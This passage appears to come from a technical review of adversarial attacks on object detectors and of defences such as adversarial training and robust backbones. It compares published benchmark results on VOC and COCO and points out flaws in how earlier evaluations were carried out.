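The JPEG defence in the first table compresses each image before classifying it. Its developers could not compute gradients through the compression, so they attacked the undefended model and tested the defence on the resulting images. When Pintor and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and attacked the whole system, accuracy fell from 74 to 1 per cent.

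Even two undefended versions of the same detector can differ this much. Winter and colleagues tested TOG on the YOLOv3 supplied with the attack and on the YOLOv3 from MMDetection, a public collection of detectors. The table shows mAP, which in their work is AP50 averaged over the classes.

| TOG version | YOLOv3 supplied with TOG | YOLOv3 from MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
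| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Change to the second most likely label | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Change to the least likely label | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted version of the attack lowered mAP by 98 per cent on the first implementation and by 22 per cent on the second. Winter and colleagues attribute the difference to poor transfer between implementations. If the second detector had been a defended version of the first, these figures would have looked like a large gain in robustness.

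An attack can fail even when the model stays the same. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduces AFOG, which computes perturbations directly on transformer-based detectors. AFOG learns the perturbation together with a map that strengthens the perturbation in some parts of the image and weakens it in others. With ten steps and a budget of about 8, AFOG lowered DETR's AP on COCO from 42.1 to 4.1.

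Winter and colleagues ran AFOG on DETR with a budget of 30, using images from VOC. AFOG resizes each image before attacking it. At that size, DETR's mAP was 13.23 on the attacked images, compared with 80.3 on clean images. When the researchers resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.56. Resizing probably weakened the attack by averaging neighbouring pixels. If one pixel is 30 levels too bright and the next is 30 levels too dark, their average is unchanged. Chow and colleagues had already treated transfer between resolutions as a separate question from transfer between models.

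An attack can also weaken when it is computed on a model with a different architecture from the target's. Yahn and colleagues compare published results on detectors that use Swin, a transformer backbone. Five attacks computed on other models left AP between 42.3 and 50.7. AFOG, computed on the target itself with half the budget, lowered AP from 56.8 to 7.3. The figures come from different papers, so the Swin detectors may not be identical. An attack that begins on another model can still be strong if it runs for enough steps. GARSDC lowered DETR's AP to 6.0, but took more than 3,000 steps.

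### The benchmark of Winter and colleagues

Winter and colleagues tested seven COCO-trained detectors from MMDetection on the VOC 2007 test set to compare recent attacks under the same conditions. COCO includes all 20 VOC classes, so the detectors needed no retraining.

The benchmark covers only attacks on the whole image, not patches, because patch size and ε cannot be compared directly. It also leaves out TOG and AFOG because they transferred or survived resizing poorly. Of the four remaining attacks, CAA and EBAD change labels. CAA chooses false labels that fit the rest of the scene and computes its perturbations on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together. EBAD uses the same two models but also queries a "victim" detector and adjusts the attack according to the victim's loss. OSFD distorts the backbone's features and causes errors of all kinds. PhantomSponges adds the same perturbation to every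 image to create many false boxes, which also slows NMS. The benchmark has no vanishing attack, because no recent one had public code.

Because the attacks apply ε differently, CAA's largest change to any pixel value averaged 44 at ε = 10, while EBAD's was exactly 10. OSFD's largest change was smaller than EBAD's, but its perturbations were more noticeable according to LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. OSFD scored 0.17 to 0.20 and EBAD scored 0.11 at ε = 10, where 0 means the images are identical. Winter and colleagues could hardly see changes below 0.2 but noticed artefacts above 0.3. EBAD scored 0.40 at ε = 30 and 0.62 at ε = 50, so its perturbations are clearly visible at those settings.

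The table shows how much each attack lowered mAP, as a percentage of the clean value. CAA and EBAD used ε = 30. EBAD queried YOLOv3, and OSFD and PhantomSponges were computed on the same model.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
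| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 18.8% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 10.9% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 19.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 2.3% |

CAA and EBAD did the most damage to YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, the models used to compute them. OSFD transferred much better, and DINO, a recent transformer-based detector, was the only one to lose less than 84 per cent of its mAP. DETR is also transformer-based, but it lost about as much as Faster R-CNN, which has the same ResNet-50 backbone. This makes sense because OSFD attacks backbone features.

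No attack in the benchmark was computed on DINO itself, and Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain its good results. Yahn and colleagues did attack a DINO detector directly, in a different implementation with a Swin-L backbone, and AFOG cut its AP on COCO from 56.8 to 7.3, a drop of 87 per cent. In the benchmark, OSFD reduced DINO's mAP by 40.2 per cent when the images were computed on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone belongs to the same Swin family as DINO's, compared with 15.4 per cent when they were computed on Faster R-CNN.

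### Fine-tuning on clean images

The second half of the benchmark compares training sets. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned the COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked versions of the VOC 2007 training images, YOLOv3 for 50 epochs and Faster R-CNN for 20. As a control, they also fine-tuned both models on the same images without any attack, which shows how much of the improvement comes from further training on VOC rather than from the attacks.

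The table shows mAP for YOLOv3. Numbers after CAA and EBAD are their ε values, and all the OSFD images come from YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA 10 | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (undefended) | 75.8 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
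| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| OSFD 75%, EBAD 50 25% | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised mAP under EBAD 10 from 22.0 to 48.7, while training on EBAD 10 raised it to 70.1. More than half of the apparent gain from adversarial training (26.7 of 48.1 points) therefore also occurs with clean fine-tuning alone. For Faster R-CNN, clean fine-tuning raised mAP under EBAD 10 by less, from 28.9 to 38.0.

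Winter and colleagues attribute this to a smaller gap between the training and test data. The original detectors were trained on COCO, while the fine-tuned ones were also trained on VOC, the source of the test images. The gain was mainly in classification. The classification success ratio (CSR) rose from 42.1 to 60.9 per cent, while AP_loc, which ignores labels, rose only from 64.7 to 65.6. Fine-tuning on VOC may also make a detector less likely to predict the 60 COCO classes that VOC lacks. This would help if, for example, EBAD had tried to make the detector label a horse as a zebra, which is not a VOC class.

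The smaller gap is probably not the whole explanation, because clean mAP should then have risen too, and for YOLOv3 it stayed at 75.8. The attack images may also have been out of date. If Winter and colleagues computed them on the original YOLOv3, they were transfer attacks on the fine-tuned one, whose weights had changed. This would explain why fine-tuning on clean images hardly affected OSFD, the attack that transferred best between detectors. It would also explain why fine-tuning weakened EBAD 10 more than EBAD 50, since only the size of a perturbation could compensate once it no longer matched the weights. EBAD 10 did nearly as much damage as EBAD 50 on the original detector (an mAP of 22.0 compared with 18.1), but much less on the fine-tuned one (48.7 compared with 28.1).

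Training on OSFD images raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6 to 69.1, whereas the control, training on clean images, raised it only to 8.3. Adversarial training clearly taught the detector to cope with OSFD images, but whether this result shows that it would cope with new ones depends on how the researchers made the test images.

### Were the test images recomputed?

The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 under CAA 10. The undefended detector fell from 75.8 to 12.3 under the same attack. An attack computed on the trained detector would very likely have some effect. Li and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on attacks updated throughout training, and it still lost more than half of its AP50 under a new white-box attack.

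Training on OSFD raised mAP under CAA 10 by 61.6 points. The smaller gap between datasets explains at most part of this gain, since fine-tuning on clean images raised mAP by 15.7 points, about a quarter as much.

Training only on attacked images probably explains why the attacked score is 0.4 points higher than the clean one. The detector never saw an unaltered VOC image during fine-tuning, so a mildly perturbed image may resemble its training data more than a clean one does. When a quarter of the training images were clean, the order reversed, with scores of 72.8 on clean images and 72.3 under CAA 10. With three quarters clean, the scores were 74.1 and 70.6. The 0.4-point difference could also be chance. Clean mAP was 71.8 when half of the training images were clean, lower than when none were, which suggests that results from single training runs can vary by a point or more.

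Neither explanation accounts for why the attack did so little damage. Winter and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the test images against the fine-tuned detectors. They describe the attacks as white-box attacks on "the tested detector", which could mean the detector's weights before or after fine-tuning. They also say they tested the fine-tuned detectors on the same set of attacks used in the first half of the benchmark, where no detector had a defence.

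The Faster R-CNN results suggest that the tests after training reused images computed on the original detector. Before fine-tuning, OSFD images computed on Faster R-CNN damaged it more than those computed on YOLOv3, with an mAP of 3.4 compared with 7.4. After training on OSFD, the order reversed, with an mAP of 67.4 on its "own" images and 65.1 on those from YOLOv3. The same reversal occurred with all ten Faster R-CNN training sets that included OSFD images. Images recomputed on the trained detector should have remained more damaging than those from YOLOv3. But if the test images came from the original Faster R-CNN, as the training images did, the two sets would be similar, and the trained detector would handle those test images more easily than images from YOLOv3.

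Gradient masking could also produce this reversal. Athalye and colleagues list transfer attacks that beat white-box attacks as one of its signs. In either case, the results would overstate the detector's robustness.

Reuse is more plausible because OSFD is slow. It takes 44 seconds per image on the graphics card that Winter and colleagues used for timing, or about 60 hours for the 4,952 test images. Recomputing OSFD for all 48 detectors they fine-tuned would have taken about four months on one card, though it would still have been possible because they had access to a supercomputer. Not every result points to reuse, since attacked mAP exceeded clean mAP in several YOLOv3 tests but in none of the Faster R-CNN tests. It is therefore an inference that the test images were not recomputed, though the reversal in the YOLOv3 tests is strong evidence for it.

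### Mixed training sets

Winter and colleagues conclude that the best training set mixes strong attacks with different goals. YOLOv3 trained only on OSFD images had an mAP of 53.5 under EBAD 50. Replacing a quarter of those images with EBAD 50 images raised this to 64.8, while mAP under OSFD and on clean images fell by half a point or less. The same replacement raised Faster R-CNN's mAP under EBAD 50 from 51.5 to 62.1, but lowered its mAP by 1.6 points under OSFD images computed on Faster R-CNN.

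The strength of the training attack also mattered. Training on OSFD protected detectors fairly well against CAA and against EBAD up to ε = 30, but training on CAA or EBAD protected them less well against OSFD. The difference was especially clear for Faster R-CNN, which scored 67.4 under its own OSFD images after training on OSFD, but only 38.0 after training on CAA 30 and 33.7 after training on EBAD 50.

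They also recommend training only on attacked images, because adding clean ones usually reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. When YOLOv3 was trained with CAA 30, reducing the share of attacked images from 100 to 25 per cent raised clean mAP by 2 points but lowered mAP under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. When it was trained with OSFD itself, the same change raised clean mAP by 0.6 points and lowered mAP under OSFD by only 5. The best proportion therefore depends on the attack and on how often the operator expects it.

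These results are useful when the attack is fixed. For example, an attacker might download a public YOLOv3, compute adversarial images on it and use them against a company's fine-tuned version without seeing the new weights. Training on a mixed set seems to help considerably in that situation. It also helped against CAA 30, an attack absent from the training set, where mAP was 69.6 for the mixture and 65.1 for OSFD alone. However, CAA is related to EBAD, since both change labels and use the same two source models.

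The benchmark offers little evidence about adaptive attacks. PhantomSponges shows why results on fixed images may not carry over to them. This attack adds the same pattern to every image. After training on that pattern, YOLOv3 scored 73.0 with it and 74.1 without it. The detector had learned to handle that one pattern, but its mAP under OSFD was only 27.3. An attacker with the retrained weights could compute a different pattern.

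Athalye and colleagues tested a classifier trained partly in this way. Its developers attacked a first model, added the resulting images to the training set and trained a second model on that set and on new single-step attacks. The second model kept 15 per cent accuracy under an attack with a budget of about 4, while the PGD-trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent at twice that budget. The single-step attacks may partly explain the low accuracy, so the result does not isolate the effect of the stored images.

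## How much robustness remained under stronger attacks?

Some of the published gains held up under stronger attacks, and others disappeared. The main evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who re-tested earlier methods on Pascal VOC before proposing their own method, which uses a robust backbone. Earlier researchers had tested their detectors with single-step attacks, or with PGD using steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. Li and colleagues kept the usual budget of 8 but ran 20 steps of size 2. Of the step sizes they tried (a tenth, a quarter, half and all of the budget), a quarter did the most damage.

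They ran this attack on the classification loss, on the localisation loss, and on both together with weights that balance the classes. They call these attacks adaptive because they computed the adversarial images on the detector under test, with gradients through the whole network. However, they used the same three attacks on every detector and designed none of them around a particular defence.

### One change in step size

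The table shows AP50 for SSD detectors. The first number in each cell comes from the paper in which Dong and colleagues introduced RobustDet, which took some of its numbers from earlier papers. The number after the arrow comes from the re-test.

| SSD detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.5 → 76.2 | 1.8 → 1.3 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 1.2 → 1.4 |
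| MTD | 48.0 → 55.3 | 29.1 → 19.6 | 31.9 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 19.6 |
| CWAT | 51.3 → 54.2 | 22.4 → 21.0 | 36.7 → 38.5 | 19.9 → 20.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 → 75.4 | 41.5 → 0.7 | 45.2 → 3.9 | 42.4 → 1.0 |

RobustDet had by far the best reported results, but in the re-test it did slightly worse than the undefended SSD under all three attacks. Li and colleagues used the code and weights that Dong and colleagues had released, kept the same attack budget, and changed only the step size. The identical clean scores also suggest that both groups tested the same detector.

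The MTD and CWAT rows are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues retrained both methods, starting from a detector already trained on clean VOC images. The changes in score therefore reflect differences in training as well as in the attack. CWAT scored within two points of its reported result under every attack. MTD scored 9.5 points lower than reported under the classification attack and 6.2 points higher under the localisation attack.

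In the original papers, Chen and colleagues tested CWAT with different budgets and numbers of PGD steps, and Dong and colleagues found that RobustDet held up well from one step to 20. But extra steps add little strength when each is as large as the budget, because an attack that starts from the clean image can then change each pixel value only by −8, 0 or 8, as in free training. Steps of 2 allow nine values instead of three.

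Testing the attacks on the undefended SSD would not have exposed the problem either, because both reduced its AP50 to almost zero. The attack with large steps cut it to 1.8, and the attack with small steps cut it to 1.3. On RobustDet, the large steps left an AP50 of 41.5, while the small steps left only 0.7.

### RobustDet's discriminator

RobustDet, which Li and colleagues call AARD, follows from its developers' theory that clean and attacked images pull the weights in different directions. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same kernels, small grids of weights, to every image. RobustDet stores M alternative sets of kernels and mixes them afresh for each image:

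$$\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i(x)\,\theta_i$$

Here θᵢ is one set of kernels and πᵢ(x) is its share in the mixture. A separate network, the adversarial image discriminator, computes the shares from the image before the detector processes it. If the discriminator classifies the image as clean, the detector can use kernels suited to clean images, so clean AP drops very little.

An attacker can try to fool the discriminator too. Dong and colleagues foresaw this and warned that wrong shares would be disastrous for the detector. They therefore trained the discriminator with an additional loss on groups of three images:

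$$L_{\text{AID}} = \Big[\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\pi(x_a),\pi(x_p)\big) - \mathrm{JS}\big(\pi(x_a),\pi(x_n)\big) + 0.6\,\Big]_+$$

The images xₐ and xₚ are either both clean or both attacked, and xₙ is of the other kind. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with nothing in common. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The loss is therefore zero only when clean and attacked images get almost entirely different mixtures. In the developers' own test, this loss raised AP50 under the classification attack from 37.3 to 41.5.

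Li and colleagues found that the discriminator worked only against large perturbations and that attacks using several small updates could easily evade it. They do not publish measurements of its output, but their explanation fits the scores. If the discriminator mistakes an attacked image for a clean one, the detector uses kernels meant for clean images, which should be about as vulnerable as an ordinary SSD. The strict separation may have made matters worse, because the detector then makes almost no use of the kernels trained on attacks. Forcing the discriminator to choose those kernels for every attacked image would test this explanation. If AP50 recovered, the kernels would be robust to these images and the discriminator would be the cause of the low scores.

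Li and colleagues did not re-test the second version of RobustDet, which also learns to reconstruct the clean image from its features. Dong and colleagues report an AP50 of 45.9 for this version under the classification attack, but it depends on the same kind of discriminator as the version Li and colleagues tested, so it is probably vulnerable as well. RobustDet's COCO result, an AP50 of 20.6 under the classification attack, was not re-tested either and would probably also drop under a stronger attack.

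RobustDet's developers do not appear to have published a reply to the re-test. The method still appears in later work as a defence. For example, Lébé and colleagues describe it in their 2026 overview of the field without mentioning the re-test.

### The gains that held on Pascal VOC

Plain adversarial training, which attacks the detector's total loss, still provided robustness when the attack used smaller steps, and a robust backbone still added to it. The table shows AP50 under the classification attack. Without a defense, SSD scored 1.3 and Faster R-CNN scored 0.1 under this attack.

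| Detector | Training attack | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Plain | 20.7 | 25.2 |
| SSD | MTD | 19.6 | 25.1 |
| SSD | CWAT | 21.0 | 27.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Plain | 19.0 | 32.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 18.2 | 30.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | CWAT | 19.1 | 32.2 |

With an ordinary backbone, neither MTD nor CWAT beats plain training by more than 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found CWAT clearly better than their own fast version of MTD. With a robust backbone, CWAT leads by 2.5 points on SSD but has no lead on Faster R-CNN. With only one result per setting, it is hard to say whether the lead on SSD is more than chance.

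The robust backbone adds 4.5 to 6.7 points on SSD and about 13 on Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain to image resolution, since SSD received 300 × 300 pixel images and Faster R-CNN received 1000 × 600 pixel images. They did not train one detector at both resolutions, so other differences between the two designs could also contribute.

The robust backbone helped against more than one attack. With plain training on Faster R-CNN, it raised AP50 from 40.3 to 51.8 under the localisation attack and from 21.8 to 34.4 under the class-weighted attack. Still, the best score under the classification attack was 32.2, only two-fifths of the 80.4 that the undefended Faster R-CNN reaches on clean images.

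### Three detectors on COCO

Li and colleagues then applied plain adversarial training to three different types of detector on COCO: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. They halved the budget to 4, so the scores are not comparable with those on VOC. Each step was again a quarter of the budget. The table gives AP50. The undefended detectors and those with an "ordinary backbone" use ResNet-50.

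| Detector | Attack | Undefended | Ordinary backbone | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Classification | 0.1 | 18.6 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Localisation | 0.1 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Class-weighted | 0.0 | 22.1 | 29.3 | 35.9 |
| FCOS | Classification | 1.4 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| FCOS | Localisation | 4.8 | 33.9 | 44.4 | 50.8 |
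| FCOS | Class-weighted | 1.4 | 16.6 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | Classification | 0.2 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| DN-DETR | Localisation | 6.4 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 47.4 |
| DN-DETR | Class-weighted | 0.5 | 17.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 |

Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one helps in every row. The gain is about seven to ten points, except for DN-DETR under the localisation attack, where it is only 0.2.

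The strongest attack varied by detector. The classification attack did the most damage to the trained Faster R-CNN detectors, but the class-weighted attack did slightly more damage to FCOS and DN-DETR. A test that used only the classification attack would have overstated the robustness of FCOS by about one point.

### Backbone or detection head?

The robust ConvNeXt-T keeps 48.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on classifiers, compared with 36.4 per cent for the robust ResNet-50. Detectors built on the ConvNeXt-T also do better than those built on the ResNet-50, by 4.3 to 6.9 points under the classification attack.

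The newer architecture is not the only reason. Li and colleagues compared two published versions of ConvNeXt-T, which different groups had adversarially trained in different ways. One version kept 44.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack and the other 48.8 per cent. Under the classification attack, the more robust version gave all three detectors a higher AP50:

| Detector | Backbone with 44.4% | Backbone with 48.8% |
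|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 29.5 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 28.9 | 32.0 |

Clean AP50 also rose in each case, so the extra robustness did not come at the expense of accuracy on ordinary images.

Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the rest of the detector. Results under the classification attack support this, since detectors with the same robust backbone differ by at most 2.5 points. The support is weaker under the class-weighted attack, where Faster R-CNN outscores FCOS by 5.3 points when both use a robust ResNet-50 and by 5.5 points when both use a robust ConvNeXt-T. Changing the backbone adds between 3.5 and 6.6 points under the same attack, so the choice of head can matter about as much.

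Acting on their conclusion, they moved computation from the heads to the backbone. They added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T, narrowed the heads of Faster R-CNN and FCOS, and cut DN-DETR's encoder layers from six to three. AP50 under the classification attack rose by 0.9 points for Faster R-CNN, 1.6 for FCOS and 0.8 for DN-DETR. Clean AP50 rose by about a point, and all three detectors ran at least as fast as before. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, but all three detectors improved under all three attacks.

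### Small objects and false boxes

The adversarially trained FCOS and DN-DETR, like Faster R-CNN, remain weakest on small objects. The table shows COCO's stricter AP for all three detectors, each with a robust ResNet-50 backbone, on clean images and under the classification attack.

| Detector | Small, clean | Small, attacked | Large, clean | Large, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 |
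| FCOS | 16.4 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 | 5.3 | 49.6 | 26.7 |

Li and colleagues observe that the object sizes a detector handles well on clean images are also those it handles well under attack. The ranking does hold, but small objects lose a larger share of their clean AP, about 60 per cent compared with 45 per cent for large ones. Under attack, switching to ConvNeXt-T raises AP on small objects by only about two points, to between 7.1 and 8.6.

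COCO's error-analysis tool shows what kinds of mistakes the attack causes. It starts with a strict IoU threshold of 0.75 and then lowers it. Next it ignores, one after another, poorly placed boxes, confusion with similar classes, confusion with other classes, and boxes on background. The rise in AP at each stage shows how much that type of error matters. Any AP still missing at the end comes from objects that the detector did not find.

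For all three detectors, the attack mainly caused missed objects and false detections on background. Swapped labels mattered less. The attack did raise the classification loss, but this loss also rises when a detector gives a real object a lower score or scores a patch of background as an object. For a driver-assistance system, these errors mean overlooked pedestrians and unnecessary braking.

### Attacks from one trained detector to another

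Li and colleagues also exchanged attack images between six adversarially trained detectors, one for each combination of the three heads and two robust backbones. DN-DETR with ResNet-50 has an AP50 of 49.1 on clean images. Attack images computed on the same detector lowered this to 27.7. Images computed on Faster R-CNN and FCOS with the same backbone lowered it only to 33.9 and 34.0, and images computed on the three ConvNeXt-T detectors lowered it only to between 35.3 and 35.9.

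The backbone made a bigger difference for Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T, which has a clean AP50 of 55.4. Its AP50 was 32.4 on adversarial images computed against itself, 36.3 on those computed against FCOS with the same backbone, and at least 41.0 on those computed against the ResNet-50 detectors. Attacks transferred more easily between heads than between backbones.

Related backbones may behave almost like identical ones when attacks transfer between models. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks on detection and segmentation models could transfer in either direction between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, which differ mainly in depth. The attacks' detailed effects varied considerably from model to model, however, so a transferred image may cause different mistakes on its new target.

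Testing the detectors on each other's adversarial images also provides some evidence that the gains are real. White-box attacks, which used the detectors' own gradients, did more damage than transfer attacks. The opposite result would have been a sign of gradient masking.

### Comparing attacks on the same undefended model

Sometimes other researchers cannot attack a defended model again because its developers have not released it. Li and colleagues faced this problem with panoptic segmentation, a related task in which a model assigns every pixel to a class and separates individual objects, such as two neighbouring cars. Daza, Pont-Tuset and Arbeláez published results in 2022 for an adversarially trained PanopticFPN model, but neither its trained weights nor its code was available. Li and colleagues therefore compared the two groups' attacks on the undefended version.

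The usual score is panoptic quality (PQ), the product of segmentation quality (SQ) and recognition quality (RQ):

$$\mathrm{PQ} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} \mathrm{IoU}}{\mathrm{TP}}}_{\mathrm{SQ}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{TP}}{\mathrm{TP}+\tfrac12\mathrm{FP}+\tfrac12\mathrm{FN}}}_{\mathrm{RQ}}$$

TP is the number of predicted segments that match a real one, FP the number that don't, and FN the number of real segments the model missed. SQ measures how well the matched segments fit, and RQ measures how many segments the model gets right. The scores are averaged over classes, so the printed PQ is not exactly the product of the printed SQ and RQ.

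| Attack on undefended PanopticFPN | PQ | SQ | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daza and colleagues | 12.3 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| Classification attack, budget 4 | 1.5 | 48.4 | 2.4 |

The model kept about eight times as much quality under the older attack as under the newer one. Most of the difference is in recognition, so under the older attack the model still found many segments that a stronger attack could have removed.

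Daza and colleagues' adversarially trained model scored 15.9 under their own attack, compared with 12.3 for the undefended model. This gain of 3.6 points is a third of the 10.8-point difference between the undefended model's scores under the two attacks. The gain may be genuine, but the test was too weak to show how much of it would remain under a stronger attack. A PanopticFPN that Li and colleagues trained with their own recipe scored 20.6 under their stronger attack.

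*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a new attack, also called NumbOD, with several older ones on an undefended Faster R-CNN. The new attack selects the best-fitting predicted boxes for each object, pushes them towards a corner of the image and lowers their class scores relative to background. It also concentrates its changes to the image in fine texture. The detector's AP50 on COCO was 51.0 on clean images. With a budget of 8, FGSM reduced it to 17.8, TOG to 8.9, PGD to 4.0, DAG (which lowers the correct class's probability) to 3.4, and NumbOD to 0.4.

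An attack's name is a poor guide to its strength. PGD left this detector with 4.0, while Li and colleagues' PGD attack left their undefended Faster R-CNN with 0.1 at half the budget. The detectors and test images differed, but the loss, step size and number of steps probably account for much of the gap.

Testing an attack on an undefended model can reveal that the attack is weak, as it did for panoptic segmentation. But an attack that passes this test may still be too weak to evaluate a defended model. The large-step attack on SSD passed easily, yet it missed nearly all of RobustDet's weaknesses.

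### Results from other groups

Lébé and colleagues checked MTD separately by building their own version on SSD and attacking it on Pascal VOC with 40 steps of PGD, 100 of DAG and 50 of TOG. They chose these step counts so that the attacks used the full budget on every model. The budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, this would change each value by about 2.5 levels out of 255. An attack may concentrate the change in fewer places, so the budget has no exact equivalent on the scale Li and colleagues used.

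| SSD version | Clean | Classification PGD | Localisation PGD | DAG | TOG, vanishing | TOG, mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MTD with batch normalisation | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 | 21.9 | 30.3 |
| MTD without batch normalisation | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| MTD with constrained layers | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

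MTD raised AP50 substantially under every attack, including DAG and TOG, which it was not trained against. This supports the finding that ordinary adversarial training produces real robustness. The version without batch normalisation did much better than the one with it, both on clean images and under attack. An implementation detail like this can therefore matter more than the difference between MTD and plain training in the VOC tests.

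The constrained version, a form of LipSSD with looser limits, scored slightly lower under the two PGD attacks used in training and higher under the others. Without adversarial training, a model with the same constraints had an AP50 under classification PGD of 7.4 at a budget of 3 and 2.7 at a budget of 5.

LipSSD, with its stricter limits and no adversarial training, achieved more impressive results on the KITTI driving images. Its clean AP50 was only three points below that of the undefended SSD, and under classification PGD it scored 65.3 to the SSD's 22.9. But the attack was weak: a budget of 1, spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 image, would change each value by about 0.14 levels out of 255. Under localisation PGD, raising the budget to 3 lowered LipSSD from 70.4 to 48.9 and the undefended SSD from 27.5 to 7.0. LipSSD kept its advantage, although these perturbations are still faint.

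Zhou and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they adversarially fine-tuned five COCO detectors and attacked them with NumbOD. AP50 rose only from 0.38 to 0.40 for Faster R-CNN, and the largest gain, for a detector called VFNet, was from 5.5 to 7.4. Clean AP50 fell by less than three points for all five detectors, whereas Faster R-CNN lost 21 points when Li and colleagues trained it with an ordinary backbone. The fine-tuning may have been too light to change the detectors much. Zhou and colleagues give few details of it, so the experiment is weak evidence about thorough adversarial training. Running NumbOD on the robust detectors Li and colleagues released would be more informative.

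*PBCAT* adopts the recipe with a robust backbone and calls such backbones a requirement for successful adversarial training of detectors. That is too strong if success means any real gain, because adversarial training with ordinary backbones also raised Faster R-CNN from nearly zero to about 19 on both VOC and COCO. Relying on robust backbones is still a practical limitation, and *PBCAT* leaves YOLO detectors for later work because training a robust backbone for them from scratch would take too much computation.

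There is little independent evidence beyond these results. Winter and colleagues blame this on the lack of standardised evaluation, which they say makes it nearly impossible to compare attacks or defences thoroughly. No other group seems to have published a stronger attack on the robust-backbone detectors.

### How much lower could the scores go?

An attack can miss the most damaging images, so AP under any attack is only an upper limit on the detector's worst-case AP. When a tester runs several attacks, the lowest score gives the tightest limit. The three attacks on FCOS with a robust ResNet-50 left AP50 at 25.2, 44.4 and 24.0, so its worst-case AP50 is at most 24.0, and nobody knows how much lower it is. Another attack might lower that limit. In Lébé and colleagues' results, DAG, which Li and colleagues did not use, left the MTD detector without batch normalisation at 15.1, compared with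 16.8 under classification PGD.

Classifiers have a tougher standard test, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 published defences and found lower accuracy than reported in all but one case. In that case, the result was within 0.03 percentage points of that from an attack that used far more computation, with 200 iterations and 180 restarts.

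Li and colleagues took their step size from this work but did not run AutoAttack on their detectors because, they explain, it is very slow on detectors and some of its attacks are specific to classification. Its way of combining attacks would also need adapting. A classifier's answer for one image is right or wrong, so the most damaging attack is easy to identify. AP pools the boxes from all images, so a tester would first need a way to score the damage to each image. Choosing the most damaging attack for each image would probably give a lower AP than any of the three attacks alone.

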